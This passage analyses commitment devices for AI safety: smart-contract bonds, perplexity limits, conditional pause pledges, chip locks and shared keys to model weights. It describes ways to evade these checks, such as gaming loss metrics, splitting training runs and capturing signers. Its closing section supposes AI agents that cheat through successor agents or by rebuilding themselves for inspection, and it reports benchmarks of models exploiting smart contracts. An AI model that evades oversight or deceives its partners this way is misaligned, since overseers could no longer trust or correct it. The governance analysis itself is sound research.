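A commitment device has to remove or penalise a later choice. Anthropic's old pledge didn't remove any, because the company could amend its own policy. Under version 3.0, the board approves changes after consulting a separate trust with a role in the company's governance, and the company only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. By contrast, Compound's token holders had to give users at least a week's notice before changing that service's rules.

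Embarrassment and internal pressure were the only penalties left, though they seem to have had some effect. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better filters against requests for help with weapons, and it switched them on in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost. The company therefore kept the pledge while the burden was manageable and rewrote it before the burden became heavy. The payoff condition would predict this for an actor that risks only its reputation. But this is a single case, and Anthropic is the main source for the claim that the policy made a difference.

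A company can also be cautious without having promised anything. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safety and security. Reports differ on what the company delayed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a delay to training, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to the public release and limits on employees' use of the model.

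Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan. Other news may have contributed, but investors evidently didn't punish the company for waiting, so the episode is little evidence of what Anthropic would do if they did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic itself would make that judgment.

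### Which pledges code can check

Suppose that in 2023 Anthropic had put money into a smart contract that no one could change or cancel, and that would pay out if the company trained a model past a threshold without adequate safeguards. The board could not have amended that promise later. But the contract would have depended on outside reports of what the model could do and whether the safeguards were adequate, because a blockchain ledger doesn't contain that information.

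Some safety pledges suit code much better than others.

| Pledge | What code can check | What somebody else must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Keep $10 billion in escrow (locked up as a guarantee) until 2030 | The balance and the date | Nothing, if the money is the chain's own currency |
| Publish a hash of the safety policy or of a model | Whether a file matches the hash | Whether the company follows that policy or runs that model |
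| Use no more than a set amount of computing power for training | Signatures on the records, and the total | Whether the records include every chip |
| Wait 14 days before using a new model to train the next one | The time between two reported dates | Whether the dates are true |
| Maintain "adequate safeguards" | Whether an approved reporter has signed a verdict | Whether the verdict is right |

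A published hash would reveal any secret change to a policy. It would not have prevented Anthropic's change in February, which was public. The company also already posts old versions with the differences marked.

Computing records can support a stricter rule. A company could pledge to use no more than 10^27 calculations in any one training run. Equipment in the data centre would sign a record of the work done, and the contract would check the signatures and add up the calculations. It would not count work on chips that sign nothing, a gap that has to be fixed in hardware. It also could not detect a single run of 1.2 × 10^27 calculations reported as three runs of 4 × 10^26 each.

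"Adequate safeguards" is much harder to enforce in code, and so are the thresholds that trigger them. Under version 3.4, models pass the threshold for automated AI research if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They also pass it if the rate of AI progress doubles, automation is a plausible cause, and further acceleration is likely. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling that rate would mean about an 81-fold improvement in a year.

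A contract could compare 81 with 9 if someone supplied the numbers, but attributing the difference to automation requires estimating how fast the field would have moved without it. Anthropic concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It revised the threshold in April and again in July, so a contract that nobody could change would still be enforcing the definition from February.

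Biology poses a similar problem. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer easily show that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

### Who reports to the contract

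A contract that can't evaluate safeguards has to rely on someone's report about them, and the company is a poor choice to provide it. Williams and Freund note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. A contract that took $10 billion from the company after such a declaration would strengthen that reason.

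Anthropic still judges its own progress on many of its goals. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company compared the two and recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Its judgment may well be right, but a contract that released money based only on the company's report would give no further assurance that the goal had been met.

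Outside evaluators are better placed to sign reports to a contract. Johnson reports that Anthropic has brought in staff from METR, which tests AI models, and from SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and given them "employee-like access" to its models. But their access depends on the company, and putting $10 billion at stake would make it much more worthwhile to bribe, pressure or deceive them.

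Using several evaluators who report separately would make this harder. But if they were fined when their reports disagreed, as buyers and sellers are in Holden and Malani's scheme, an evaluator who alone had found a serious problem might keep quiet.

The designer also has to decide what happens to the money if nobody reports. If the company gets it back, the company gains by obstructing the evaluators, but if the company forfeits it, an evaluator can extract concessions by threatening to withdraw. Setting a deadline after which a replacement evaluator takes over would help, provided the company has no say in choosing the replacement.

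### Limits measured by perplexity

A single number would leave less room for argument. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one that most developers already measure. A language model first learns by predicting text, one word or word fragment at a time. Its perplexity measures how uncertain it is about what comes next. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the fragments that actually followed, then

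**perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)**

A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Developers often use the natural logarithm of this number, called the loss, which here is about 1.39. For both measures, lower values mean better predictions.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that companies should compare their models this way and use the results to help set shared safety standards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then called on AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards required before each step up. Under Pachocki's plan, a company would promise not to pass each limit until its ability to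 understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. A contract might detect that a company had reached a limit, but someone would still have to judge whether it had met the milestone.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes shared measurements and publishes Anthropic's own, but finds three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 summarises these drawbacks in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

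- **It misses later training.** After learning to predict text, models go through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
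- **It is easy to game.** A company can change its training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost.
- **It could encourage riskier training.** Companies that can't improve prediction would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

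A toy example shows how gaming might work. Suppose a model always gives the correct next fragment a probability of 80 percent, for a perplexity of 1.25. Its developer then adds a final step that lowers that probability to 60 percent. The perplexity rises to 1.67, though the model's best guess is still right every time. An inspector who knew about this step could remove it, but there may be many subtler methods. Inspectors also have less practice at catching a company that wants its model to look bad, because companies usually want their models to look good on benchmarks.

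Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but other evidence supports his first objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52 percent as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). If this also holds for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to those models, especially if a cap pushed companies to put all their effort into other ways of improving them.

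Halving the speed would still be a large effect. Perplexity may be a better measure than computing power, since companies keep learning to do more with the same chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one of several measures. Kaplan would also track what a model can do after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Those measures are closer to what people worry about, but using them in a contract would require more human judgment.

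### A $10 billion penalty bond

Suppose a company puts $10 billion into a contract that destroys the money if an evaluator reports that the company has broken its safety pledge. If it does break the pledge, there is an 80 percent chance that the evaluator notices and reports it correctly. The expected loss from breaking the pledge is

**0.8 × $10 billion = $8 billion**

The $8 billion bond is less than half of one percent of Anthropic's value, which the Associated Press put at roughly $1.75 trillion after the company's first day of trading, 19 November 2026. If breaking the pledge would raise that value by more than $8 billion, the bond alone would not deter the company. With an 80 percent chance of a correct report, the bond has to be at least the gain divided by 0.8.

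| Gain from breaking the pledge, as a share of $1.75 trillion | Gain | Smallest bond that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $8.75 billion | About $11 billion |
| 1% | $17.5 billion | About $22 billion |
| 5% | $87.5 billion | About $109 billion |
| 10% | $175 billion | About $219 billion |

Anthropic's share sale, the largest on record, raised about $81 billion, and even all of it would not offset a gain of 5 percent. Getting ahead of competitors in a race to build the most powerful AI systems might be worth much more.

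False reports weaken the bond further. If the evaluator has a 5 percent chance of wrongly accusing a company that kept its pledge, that company still expects to lose $0.5 billion. Breaking the pledge then costs only $7.5 billion more than keeping it. A company that fears false reports may also refuse to post a large bond.

Destroying the money avoids two problems with paying it to someone. Competitors who received it would have a reason to encourage false accusations, and any recipient could agree to hand part of it back, much as the third party in Schelling's house sale could agree to cancel the bet.

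The bond doesn't have to be the only deterrent, because a company that breaks its word may also lose staff and customers or face new laws. A bond is also much more useful for small promises. Nolan reports that Amodei wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, and that Anthropic will try a 14-day version. If skipping a 14-day wait were worth $1 billion, a $10 billion bond would easily deter it, provided someone could verify the dates. A company could post such a bond now, but the bond would not stop it from abandoning a pause if doing so were worth a tenth of the company's value.

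### Pledges that bind only if rivals join

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge was the danger of pausing alone. A pledge can avoid that danger by taking effect only once competitors have made it too. Suppose two companies each choose to pause or race, and their choices lead to these invented profits, in billions of dollars.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 60, B gets 60 | A gets 10, B gets 80 |
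| **A races** | A gets 80, B gets 10 | A gets 40, B gets 40 |

Both would rather earn 60 than 40, but each earns more by racing, no matter what the other does, so both race.

Now suppose A alone posts a $40 billion bond and promises to pause. With an 80 percent chance of a correct report, breaking the promise costs an expected $32 billion. B races anyway, and A gets $10 billion by pausing or 40 − 32 = $8 billion by racing. A therefore keeps its promise and ends up $30 billion worse off than if it had made no promise, so a company that foresees this won't sign.

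A conditional contract would hold each company's bond but take effect only once both companies had paid. If B stays out, A gets its money back and both race as before, so A loses nothing by offering. If both join, a company that races while its rival pauses makes 80 − 32 = $48 billion, less than the $60 billion it would make by pausing. If its rival races, it makes $8 billion by racing too, less than the $10 billion it would make by pausing. Each company therefore does best to keep the pledge, whatever it expects the other to do.

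The size of the bond matters here too. If each company posts $30 billion, the expected penalty for racing is $24 billion. Racing against a rival that pauses then brings $56 billion, less than the $60 billion from pausing as well. But if the rival races, racing brings $16 billion, more than the $10 billion from pausing alone. Each company would therefore pause only if it trusted the other to pause.

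Code can easily check the joining condition because deposits appear on the ledger. Anthropic's appendix is also conditional, but it depends on "strong evidence" that competitors can make "strong arguments" about safety, and Anthropic decides whether it has that evidence. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy started with strict safeguards that the company could relax if competitors fell short, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards that the company strengthens if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. When nobody knows much about what competitors are doing, the starting point largely determines which safeguards apply.

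*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts, Santos and colleagues, 2022) uses a mathematical model of an AI race to compare ways of discouraging unsafe development. It found that punishing everyone who takes risks can do harm, because it also discourages risk-taking that would benefit society. The alternative it studied lets developers choose whether to enter a binding safety agreement, and only those who enter and then break it are sanctioned, either by other developers or by an institution. This produced socially beneficial outcomes across the short races considered. The result favours pledges with penalties over both unenforced pledges and blanket punishment. But sanctions require somebody to establish that a developer acted unsafely, and the model can't provide anyone to do this.

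A conditional pledge also needs a list of the rivals who must join. If the list includes every serious developer, a single refusal keeps the pledge from taking effect. That refusal might come from an authoritarian state, since Amodei fears that such states will build powerful AI first. If the list is shorter, the companies on it could lose ground to those left off. As a compromise, the pledge could take effect once companies with, say, 90 percent of the world's advanced AI chips have joined, but someone would have to find and count the chips.

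## Locks on AI chips and model weights

A lock could hold an AI company to a promise by removing the option to break it, even if the company would gain more from doing so than it would lose in penalties. Training the most powerful AI models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and several researchers have proposed chips that stop working, or will not run certain jobs, unless people outside the company agree. If its chips had been locked this way, Anthropic would have needed somebody else's signature, as well as a new policy, to drop its promise to pause.

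| Proposal | What it locks | Who holds the keys | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Whether a chip runs, and for how long | A regulator, a manufacturer or a group | The key holder, at each renewal |
| Weekly international signatures | Whether any large AI chip runs | Three international bodies | Not specified |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Which jobs a chip accepts | Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states | Whoever must sign updates |
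| Provably compliant hardware | Which programs run | Depends on the contract | A higher-level contract, which could require a vote |
| Shared control of model weights | Whether anyone can open the model | Several people or bodies, each with part of a key | Enough of those holders together |

### Chips that need regular permission

The simplest lock is a licence that expires. In 2024 researchers at RAND proposed offline licensing. As *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) summarises the idea, a chip works only while it holds a time-limited licence from a governing authority. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a version that also limits how much work the chip may do:

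1. The authority writes a licence with an expiry date and a computing budget, and signs it with a private key.
2. The chip checks the signature itself, without contacting anyone.
3. The chip counts its work and stops when it reaches the budget or the date.

Whoever holds the signing key controls the chips. The think tank CNAS (2024) suggests giving the key to the manufacturer or a regulator, which could refuse to renew the licence of a buyer who had obtained chips in breach of export controls. Either would then have privileged control over chips in somebody else's data centre.

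In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) suggests that large AI chips should run only if three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, all provide signatures every week. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not cut off one company or exempt an army. The chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain. The aim is to let the bodies cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two if AI became dangerous. Buterin would support this only if legal liability proved too weak. He calls it a stopgap because he expects a job that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

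The all-or-nothing rule prevents favouritism, but under it the three bodies can't stop one reckless company without stopping everybody else. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes a more selective version, in which chips need a steady supply of digital tokens. A regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would share them among its chips. If the tokens expired quickly, the regulator could shut the project down by issuing no more.

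### Rules inside the chip

Licences control when a chip runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to also control what it runs. The design would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the "guarantee processor", which handles everything going in or out. Depending on its settings, the processor could report on the AI chip's work or block work that breaks a rule.

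Petrie and colleagues describe a "binding commitment" that resembles Maria's deposit. A company puts its own chips under a rule that it can't remove for a set period, and outsiders can verify this. For example, a company could promise not to use more than 10^27 calculations in a single training run before 2030.

These chips could also detect one large run reported as three small ones, which the smart contract could not do. Each chip would attach a signed receipt to its results, stating how much computing had gone into them. A chip that continued the work would add its own share to the total. If each of the three parts used 4 × 10^26 calculations and built on the one before, the last receipt would show 1.2 × 10^27. The company could prove that it had stayed below a limit without revealing the exact total. But this works only if the whole run takes place on such chips.

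A processor can't detect how people will use its results. Petrie and colleagues point out that a search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. "Adequate safeguards" would be hard to define here too. David Dalrymple, one of the four authors, originally imagined chips that would enforce an agreed set of rules by themselves, with limits on how anyone could change those rules. The four now consider key parts of that vision infeasible, at least for early versions, so people would have to keep updating the rules.

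*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that a few major states or blocs act as approvers, who would all have to sign any new set of rules for the chips. Each set would expire after about three months. If the approvers couldn't agree on a replacement, a majority could extend the old one. Without that option, any approver could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Even with it, if there were only three approvers, two could threaten to withhold the extension until the third gave them what they wanted.

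Tegmark and Omohundro go further and propose hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a formal specification. They call the rules "provable contracts", a generalisation of smart contracts that would also govern physical equipment such as drones and laboratory machines. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro explains that an AI system would submit each proposed action with a proof that the contract allows it, and a small program would check the proof before the action was carried out. People would need to trust only the checker and the specification, even if they couldn't understand the AI system or its proof.

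AI systems now write long machine-checked proofs, so producing them is less of an obstacle than it was in 2023. Writing the specification is still hard, and a proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. "Nobody gets in without a valid password" is fairly easy to state formally, but "don't harm humans" is not. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with the easy cases. Omohundro adds that provable contracts would need secure equipment and a place in the legal system, so people would still have to rely on courts.

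### Sharing the key to a model

A trained model consists of a long list of numbers called weights, and anyone who has a copy and suitable computers can run it. A company could encrypt the weights and divide the key among, say, itself, a regulator and an independent body, so that any two of them could decrypt the weights but none could alone.

A toy example shows how a key can be split among three holders. Suppose the key is 7. Each holder's share is their number multiplied by a secret 4, plus 7, reduced to the remainder after division by 17. Holder 1 gets 11, holder 2 gets 15 and holder 3 gets 2. Any two holders can combine their shares to work out both the 4 and the 7. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because every possible key would fit their share.

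But splitting the key protects only the encrypted copy. If the holders unlock the model on an ordinary computer, whoever runs that computer could keep the weights. The company might also have another copy, and outsiders would struggle to prove that it didn't.

Petrie and colleagues propose a partial solution in which chips would encrypt a model's weights before the weights left the chip, so that only approved chips could use them. One country could then give another permanent, private use of a model without letting the recipient copy it or remove its safeguards. The chips could also require several states to approve a large training run, so that controls would apply before anyone had weights to copy.

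### What exists in late 2026

Some parts of these locks are already in use. In December 2024, CNAS pointed out that hardware in iPhones blocks unauthorised apps, and that Google can check remotely whether anyone has compromised the chips in its data centres. CNAS had earlier reported that some commercial products use hardware operating licences. But these systems serve the company that sells or owns the equipment, and no rival government has to trust them.

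Full locks on AI chips are still proposals. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* says that current chips don't have offline licensing, and that nobody can add it later unless the chips already have suitable firmware (built-in software). Petrie and colleagues expected that strong physical security and good verification methods could take several years. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, call for a publicly backed research programme.

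Location checks are closer to use. A server at a known place sends a message to a chip, which signs a reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds shows the chip is no more than about 1,500 kilometres away. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) think exporters or regulators could introduce such checks within about a year, using functions that chips already have. In September 2026 they still classed the method as "novel", meaning nobody was using it to verify export controls.

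The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026. A location check can reveal that a chip has moved, but doesn't stop it from working. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should require new chips to confirm their location in order to run, which would turn the check into a lock. Even then, the lock would control where a company trains a model but do little to enforce a promise about safety.

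### Three signers who must all agree

Suppose three bodies have to sign every week, and a company wants its chips to keep running when they ought to stop. Through bribes, threats or persuasion, it has a 30 percent chance of capturing each body. If these chances are independent, the probability that it captures all three is

**0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%**

Requiring all three bodies to sign also means that a single mistaken refusal stops work. If each body independently makes this mistake 10 percent of the time, all three sign 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9 percent of the time. Work is therefore wrongly stopped about 27 percent of the time, or about 14 weeks a year. Requiring fewer signatures reduces these stoppages, but it also reduces the number of bodies an actor needs to capture.

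| Signatures needed | Chance that the company captures enough bodies | Chance of a wrongful stop |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| Any two | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| Any one | 65.7% | 0.1% |

When all three bodies must sign, someone who wants to stop the chips needs to capture only one. At the same odds of capturing each body, they have a 65.7 percent chance of success. A rule that makes it hard to continue dangerous work therefore also makes blackmail easier.

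The 2.7 percent depends on the three bodies giving in independently, which is unlikely if they rely on the same few governments for money and protection. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of an international crisis in which those governments demand that AI work continue. In a crisis, each body gives in with a probability of 90 percent, and otherwise with a probability of 15 percent. Each body's overall chance of giving in is still 30 percent:

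**0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.3**

But the chance that all three give in is now

**0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.15³ ≈ 0.149, or 14.9%**

That is more than five times the original estimate, although no single body has become easier to capture.

Adding signers would help less than it seems. With ten independent bodies, the chance of capturing all of them would be about six in a million, but with the same risk of a crisis as before, that chance would be about 7 percent. Wrongful refusals would also stop work 65 percent of the time. Choosing bodies that depend on different governments would help more than adding bodies. Buterin's requirement that at least one have no military ties would partly do this, though that body might still depend on the same governments as the others.

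### How far blockchains are a guide

A large enough coalition of signing-key holders can override the rule, just as a coalition of validators or security council members can. Three key-holding bodies are also easier to approach than nine members of Arbitrum's council, let alone the thousands of operators who would have to install an Ethereum fork.

Signers are also targets for legal orders, as Arbitrum's token holders were. A judge or government could order a body to sign or refuse. Many international organisations have immunity from national courts, but their host countries can still put pressure on their staff and funding.

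Emergencies may be the hardest test. When blockchain operators thought following the rules would cost too much, they often got around them. If hospitals and power grids came to depend on AI, a refusal to sign would itself create an emergency, and companies might reasonably expect the signers to give in. A smaller threat would be more believable. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips with expired rules could fall back on a basic set that still allows small jobs and models already confirmed as safe. The signers could then stop new development without turning off everything else, but Aarne and Petrie expect this to be very difficult to build at first.

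The comparison with blockchains fails when people disagree with a decision. Ethereum users who opposed the 2016 fork could keep running the old software, whereas the owner of a chip whose licence has expired has no similar way to keep using it. That makes the lock stronger against a company, but it also removes a check on the people who hold the keys, since a laboratory they treat unfairly would have to find other chips.

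Few firms can make advanced chips, so a government could require them to build in locks without persuading every buyer. That concentration also means that a hidden flaw in one widely used design could affect chips worldwide. Countries with their own chip factories could leave an agreement by going back to making chips without locks. Aarne and Petrie expect such an exit to be gradual enough for others to react, and point out that no country makes everything needed for the most advanced chips. Any new system would be weaker at first because older chips without locks would remain useful for years.

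Some mistakes would also be harder to reverse than on a blockchain, where operators can sometimes return stolen money weeks later. If the signers wrongly allow a dangerous model and its weights spread, they cannot recall every copy.

### Tamper evidence and mutual inspection

Supporters allow for flaws in the hardware. In Petrie and colleagues' design, tampering with the enclosure would erase the chip's private key, so the chip could no longer sign claims about its work. Tampering might also disable the chip permanently. Inspectors would look for missing or damaged devices, and intelligence agencies would search for secret data centres.

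Rival countries might still suspect each other of hiding weaknesses in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest two blocs could each make a guarantee processor to the same specification, and every device would contain one from each. If the two processors gave different results, the device would lock. A third country could trust the device without trusting either bloc, as long as it believed the blocs weren't working together. This would cost more, but Aarne and Petrie think even raising the added cost from 5 to 10 percent would be acceptable. The blocs would still have to agree on an enclosure, or put one enclosure inside another.

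Inspections can fail too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment that accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of setting up dummy servers to hide that the real ones had gone to China. They recommend that inspectors verify who is showing them around and check that the equipment works. The case supports combining inspections with location checks, since neither is enough alone.

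Another reply is that an agreement can last even if someone could eventually get around the lock, provided that doing so doesn't pay. Aarne and Petrie model two states that have agreed to restrain AI development. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. If one breaks it, both start racing. Let *W* be the value of winning that race, *d* the chance that it ends in catastrophe, and *p* the chance that the state that broke the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe are both worth zero. Neither state gains by breaking the agreement if

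***W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1**

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the agreement holds as long as *p* is below about 74 percent. Early detection helps by keeping *p* low. But if winning is worth 2, the limit falls to about 56 percent, so a fairly small head start would make cheating worthwhile. The model may also be too optimistic, because a state might prefer defeat to catastrophe, which would make racing less frightening than the model assumes.

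Aarne and Petrie conclude that states might be more likely to keep an agreement if the chips only reported violations instead of blocking them. If one side cheated, the other could respond at once. With locked chips, a state that found a way around the rules could race ahead while its rivals' chips were still locked. However, if an agreement based on reporting broke down, every side would have unrestricted chips, and a race could start suddenly.

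The argument for locks is stronger when the promise comes from a company. A company that buys its chips from a few regulated manufacturers can't easily get them elsewhere, and it has little hope of keeping government inspectors out. So a lock might hold it to a pledge to pause even if breaking the pledge were worth far more than any bond it could post. But the governments that control the signatures could still let it go ahead.

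## Commitments by AI systems and promises made to them

AI systems have begun to hold cryptocurrency, sign transactions and publish smart contracts. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks largely on its own) can therefore make a promise in code, as the exchange did, or rely on one, as the exchange's customers did. A company can also use a contract to limit what an agent can do without asking whether it agrees.

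### Agents that bind themselves to one another

Suppose two agents working for different firms each hold a data file that is worth $5 to the other. They have already swapped encrypted copies, and each now has to reveal the key to its own file. Revealing the key costs the agent's firm $2, because the firm no longer has the data to itself.

| | B reveals its key | B withholds its key |
|---|---|---|
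| **A reveals its key** | A gets $3, B gets $3 | A loses $2, B gets $5 |
| **A withholds its key** | A gets $5, B loses $2 | Both get nothing |

Whatever the other agent does, each is $2 better off withholding its key, so both end up with nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the same problem that faced the two AI companies choosing whether to pause or race. A smart contract that holds a deposit from each agent can solve it:

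1. Each agent deposits $3 and publishes a hash of its key. If only one deposit arrives, the contract returns it.
2. Once both deposits are in, each agent has an hour to send its key to the contract, which checks the key against the hash.
3. The contract returns the deposit of an agent that sent the right key and destroys the deposit of one that didn't.

An agent that withholds its key while the other reveals now gets 5 − 3 = $2, less than the $3 it would get by revealing too. If the other agent withholds, revealing loses $2 but withholding loses $3. So each agent does best by revealing, and any deposit above $2 would have the same effect. But the contract can't check whether the files are any good, since the key to a nonsense file also matches its hash.

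The contract has to wait for both deposits, as the AI companies' conditional pledge did. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) says more generally that a conditional commitment can overcome a prisoner's dilemma but an unconditional one can't.

Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, argue that AI agents will need code-enforced commitments because regulation is too slow for them and a central operator is too easy to corrupt. Their example is a crossing where a signal recommends a speed to each of two cars. In one case, the signal tells one car to stop and the other to proceed with caution. Proceeding with caution is worth 6 to the second driver and driving fast is worth 7, so the penalty for ignoring the signal must be more than 1.

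A driver could also bribe whoever operates the signal. A driver gets about 4.3 on average from obeying an honest signal and 7 from one that always favours them, so the driver and the operator could share a gain of about 2.7 each time. Nobody could prove the bribe from a single signal, because an honest signal sometimes gives the same result by chance.

Moving the signal to a blockchain removes the single operator but brings in other middlemen. Block producers can read pending transactions and insert their own just before or after them. Most working systems also depend on catching and penalising cheats, which fails when the gain from cheating is much larger than the penalty. Sun and colleagues mention a $20 million loss caused this way.

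Commitment can also make a deal very unequal. Suppose one agent commits first to revealing its key only if the other also pays it $2.99. Accepting leaves the other agent with one cent, which is still better than nothing. In experiments that Sun and colleagues cite, AI agents learned to propose contracts that gave them nearly all the gains from cooperating. Several of the paper's authors worked for the Ethereum Foundation or Flashbots, a company that studies how block producers profit from ordering transactions. They know these problems well, but they also have an interest in people using blockchains. Their paper calls for experiments with AI agents on real commitment devices but doesn't report any.

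### Successors and rewritten agents

A deposit binds whoever paid it, but an AI agent may not stay the same agent. Its operator can replace the underlying model, the agent might rewrite parts of itself, or it could set up a second agent that made no commitment. Suppose an agent promises a supplier not to buy from a rival before June, then passes its orders to a new agent, which buys from the rival before then. If the contract checks only the first agent's address, it returns the full deposit. The contract could instead cover purchases by any agent linked to the firm, but someone would then have to determine which agents are linked.

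In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, an analysis for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Leskelä examines other ways AI systems could make their promises credible. Early researchers in the field imagined agents that read each other's source code and cooperated only if they approved of it. Leskelä doubts this would work with anything like today's systems, because their inner workings are hard to interpret. Nobody can predict a salamander's next move from a snapshot of its brain, and even a much more capable AI system might find other AI systems just as hard to read.

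More advanced systems might rebuild themselves in a form that others could check. But a system planning to cheat could first change its surroundings, for instance by starting a separate program that will later act against its partner. Anyone who inspected the rebuilt system would then find nothing wrong.

Agents could also work together to build a far more capable system that judges whether each of them is sincere, although keeping it ahead of them all would take a lot of resources. Reputation helps less as the stakes grow, because an agent might keep its word for years while little is at stake, then cheat once it could eliminate its rivals and no longer need their trust.

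In Leskelä's scheme, smart contracts would count as simple automatic devices, which other agents can trust because they are easy to understand. But they are hard to adjust or correct when something unexpected happens, and Leskelä mentions that odd weather has contributed to near-launches of nuclear weapons. Simple devices are also better suited to destructive threats than to detailed trade agreements, because a threat needs little more than a trigger and an action. Giving AI systems better commitment devices could therefore make both cooperation and extortion easier.

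### How well AI systems find flaws in contracts

A company that distrusts its own AI agent might limit what the agent can spend. For example, it could put 300 ether into a contract that releases at most 1 ether a day to the agent. The limit relies on the fourth premise, that the code is sound, and the agent may be good at finding flaws in the code.

In 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, tested AI models in simulation on 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited. Ten models together exploited 207 of them. The models might have read about some of these attacks during training, so the researchers separately examined contracts attacked after the models' training data ended. Three models together exploited 19 of these, about 56 percent, taking $4.6 million in simulated funds.

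OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (February 2026) describes a test of AI agents on 117 smart-contract flaws that auditors had found. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 percent at exploiting flaws, compared with 33.3 percent for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. The agents did worse at finding all the flaws in a contract and at repairing flaws without breaking something else. OpenZeppelin (2026), which audits smart contracts, reviewed the test and objected that at least four of its "high severity" flaws could not be exploited in practice.

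In May 2026 an updated version of the Anthropic test used 12 flaws that had become public since the start of the year. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, making $35 million in simulation. No other model tested exploited all 12, and the next best made about $20 million. Across Anthropic's recent models, simulated revenue was doubling every 0.7 months.

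The doubling time is less informative than it looks because revenue depends mostly on how much money the contracts held. In the 2025 results, two flaws accounted for 92 percent of revenue. These tests also used only contracts with known flaws, so they don't show how often a model would break a contract that seems sound. In one experiment that came closer to measuring this, Xiao and colleagues had two models examine 2,849 recently published contracts with no known flaws. Both models found the same two new flaws, worth $3,694 altogether. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract.

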